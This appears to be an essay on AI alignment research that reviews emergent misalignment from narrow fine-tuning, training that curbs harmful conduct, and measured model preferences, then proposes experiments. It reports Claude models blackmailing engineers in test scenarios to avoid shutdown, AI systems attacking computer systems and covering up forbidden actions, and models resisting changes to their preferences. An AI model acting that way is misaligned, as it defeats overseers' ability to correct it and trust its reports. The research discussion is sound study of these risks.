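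The concept of a villain resembles a natural latent in some ways. Readers can often identify a villain from a few lines of dialogue and then predict much of what the character will do in other scenes. Nobody has measured mediation or redundancy for this concept. But if the comparison is right, it is a concrete case of the symmetry argument, because a harmful disposition would rest on a concept that the model learned for the same reason it learned "tree" or "doctor".

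The concept may be natural only for minds that learn from human writing. Stories often give one character many kinds of wickedness, and a mind that had never read stories might not group them together. These experiments also mostly measure answers to questions, and a model that says it would like to rule the world doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal of doing so.

### How much the training data matters

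In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to their fine-tuning examples. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character, which should be about equally harmful on every subject. Models that were merely instructed to act evil didn't show the pattern. The researchers drew questions from a set of 822 and measured distance using the original model's internal vectors. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the layer of the network that gave the best fit, so distance predicts individual answers less well than the figure suggests.

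The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, broad harm fell by about half on average.

They also questioned whether all such models share one direction for harmfulness. In one model, the directions they found after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The cosine between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more harmful.

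This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic persona feature in every broadly harmful model they examined, including the one trained on code. The two groups used different models and methods. Li and colleagues' directions average over everything that distinguishes one set of answers from another, including format, so two directions could be nearly perpendicular and still share a feature. But that would not explain why removing one direction made the other model worse. The disposition is clearly much broader than the training examples, but it looks less likely to be controlled by a single mechanism than the first reports suggested.

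Narrow solutions are still hard to find by ordinary means. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, hoping that training would reach a different solution. They found no strong run that fit the examples equally well and was less broadly harmful.

### Reversing the change

A goal's attachment to a concept can be unstable even when the concept is stable. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, harmful answers had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The model presumably still had its concept of a villain, since 35 steps are unlikely to erase what it had learned from fiction, but it no longer behaved like a villain by default.

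Some of the reversal may have been superficial. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the broad behavior and does less to undo what the model first learned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of harmful behavior did not fully return to their original level within 180 steps.

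Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to switch a smaller model back and forth between bad and good financial advice. At first, just 40 good examples were enough to make it harmless again, and a second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice could make the model harmful again. They did not repeat the experiment with GPT-4o, so their result doesn't overturn OpenAI's, but it does mean that a fast recovery may depend on surface features of the new data.

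### Teaching good behavior

Good behavior can also spread beyond the training examples, though the best evidence suggests this takes more care. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this. It mainly measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes.

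The obvious first method, training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaves well, reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Another set of examples did as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The examples are quite unlike the test, because the model doesn't make the choice itself or take any actions. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for bad behavior. The result depended on the quality of the reasoning. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

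Giving reasons may help because it rules out unwanted goals. An example in which an AI declines to blackmail someone fits the goal "respect people", but also "avoid obvious traps" and "ignore compromising emails". If the AI explains that blackmail would violate someone's privacy and undermine a legitimate decision, the last two goals fit much less well. Bad advice with no innocent purpose may not need an explanation because few decent characters would give it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

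Training on documents also helped. Researchers wrote texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on these before teaching it to hold conversations. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training was also aimed at preventing harm.

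The good behavior depended partly on the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude. Models trained on the documents also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. An engineer trying to give a model a goal could therefore give it only to one character, which the model might set aside in an unfamiliar situation.

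*Teaching Claude Why* describes methods that its researchers chose because they generalized well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a later account from the same company, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need to look inside their models to explain such behavior and to anticipate how training will affect it. Training can apparently attach behavior to a broad ethical concept, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so.

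### Whether preferences become more alike

All these experiments give a model a new disposition. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) instead measured the preferences that 23 language models already had, and tested whether more capable models have more similar preferences.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model saw two at a time and had to choose one. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, treating each outcome's utility as a normally distributed quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

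$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

where $\Phi(d)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If the means are equal, $d$ is zero and the model should choose each outcome half the time.

Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test made choices that fit such utilities better. The largest models preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in under 1% of sampled triples. Higher-scoring models also had utilities more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility convergence* and think the models' overlapping training text is a likely cause.

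Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences, especially large changes, which resembles the goal protection that Ruthenis expects. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

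The method allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, so a model has to state a preference even if it has none. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, but averaging can't show whether a model would rather have declined to choose. Exchange rates between lives seem especially vulnerable to this. The researchers also checked preferences against free answers, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities are more than a product of the format, though the check still only compares one kind of statement with another.

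Noise could also create some of the apparent convergence. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of $r$, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the shares of the variation in their measured utilities that isn't noise, the measured correlation is about

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.9 for every pair of models. If half the variation in the small models' utilities is noise, the measured correlation between them will be 0.45. If only 5% of the variation in the large models' utilities is noise, their measured correlation will be about 0.86. The large models would look much more alike even though the true similarity was the same. Since less capable models were also less consistent, noise probably explains part of the trend, but how much is unknown without an estimate of the noise.

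Even real convergence among these models would be weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because they learned from much the same text and companies trained many of them to be similar kinds of assistant. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and these preferences carried over to new questions. So a little more training can change a model's preferences without needing to change its intelligence.

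### A direct test

A direct test would deepen a model's understanding of what exists, without training it toward a different goal, and then check whether the goal had changed. None of these experiments does this. Fine-tuning on bad advice changes a model's disposition but leaves its knowledge of the world mostly unchanged.

The heating agent would be a good subject. Researchers could build a simulated room containing moving particles, a heater, a fan and a thermometer. The agent would have a world model that learns to predict its observations, a scoring network that rates the world model's states, and a planner that looks for actions that lead to high-scoring states. Researchers would first give the agent coarse sensors, train it to keep the room at 20 °C, and confirm that it could.

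Then they would stop all training on the goal, give the agent sensors that detect individual particles, and retrain its world model until it predicted the new observations well. Retraining would scramble the internal vectors that the scoring network uses, so the goal would fail for a trivial reason. To prevent this, the agent could save its old observations and the scores it gave them, and use them to refit the scoring network to the new world model. In the old observations, the thermometer reading, the particles' total speed and their random motion would always rise and fall together, so the saved data would not determine which of these the goal was about.

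Researchers would settle that by testing the agent in rooms where the three quantities diverge, for example with a strong fan running or a match under the thermometer. They could see which quantity the agent kept steady, and whether agents with different random starting points kept the same one steady.

To find out whether natural concepts make goals more stable, they would need a second group of agents with a goal about something less natural, such as the momentary pressure on one small patch of wall. The goals would have to be equally easy to achieve at the start. Each group would also need control agents that received the same amount of extra training with the old sensors, because networks can forget things during any further training. Let $R$ be the share of test rooms in which an agent achieves its original goal, as its designers defined it. The loss due to the deeper world model is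 $R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{deepened}}$, and the result of interest is

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{deepened}})_{\text{patch}} - (R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{deepened}})_{\text{temperature}}$$

If success fell from 90% to 50% for the patch of wall and from 90% to 85% for temperature, $\Delta$ would be 35 percentage points, which would support the idea that natural concepts protect goals. A $\Delta$ near zero would count against it. Repeating the test with a goal of 80 °C would check the symmetry argument. If the argument is right, success should fall about as much as it does for 20 °C.

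An agent could fail because it no longer had the concept of temperature, or because it had the concept but its goal had attached to something else. A simple readout, trained to recover the temperature from the new world model's internal vectors, would help distinguish these cases. The basic design tests a refinement of the world model. To test a correction, researchers could let the agent discover that its heater is weaker than it had believed. To test an expansion, they could introduce a room with two gases that stay at different temperatures.

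A similar test on a language model could use an invented science. Researchers would train the model on documents about a fictional substance, teach it to conserve that substance while running a factory, and then train it on further documents in which the substance turns out to be two different things. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents work better than conversations for teaching a model new facts, but they warn that a model can memorise documents without absorbing them. Before testing the model's goal, the researchers would therefore have to confirm that it used the new theory to make predictions. They should examine its internal vectors as well as its written reasoning, since Lindsey reports that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

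A language model's training data also includes discussions of caloric and phlogiston, so the model might transfer its goal to new concepts by imitating what people did when those theories were abandoned. The simulated heating agent would have no human examples to copy, but its world would be so simple that success there might not generalize to a richer one.
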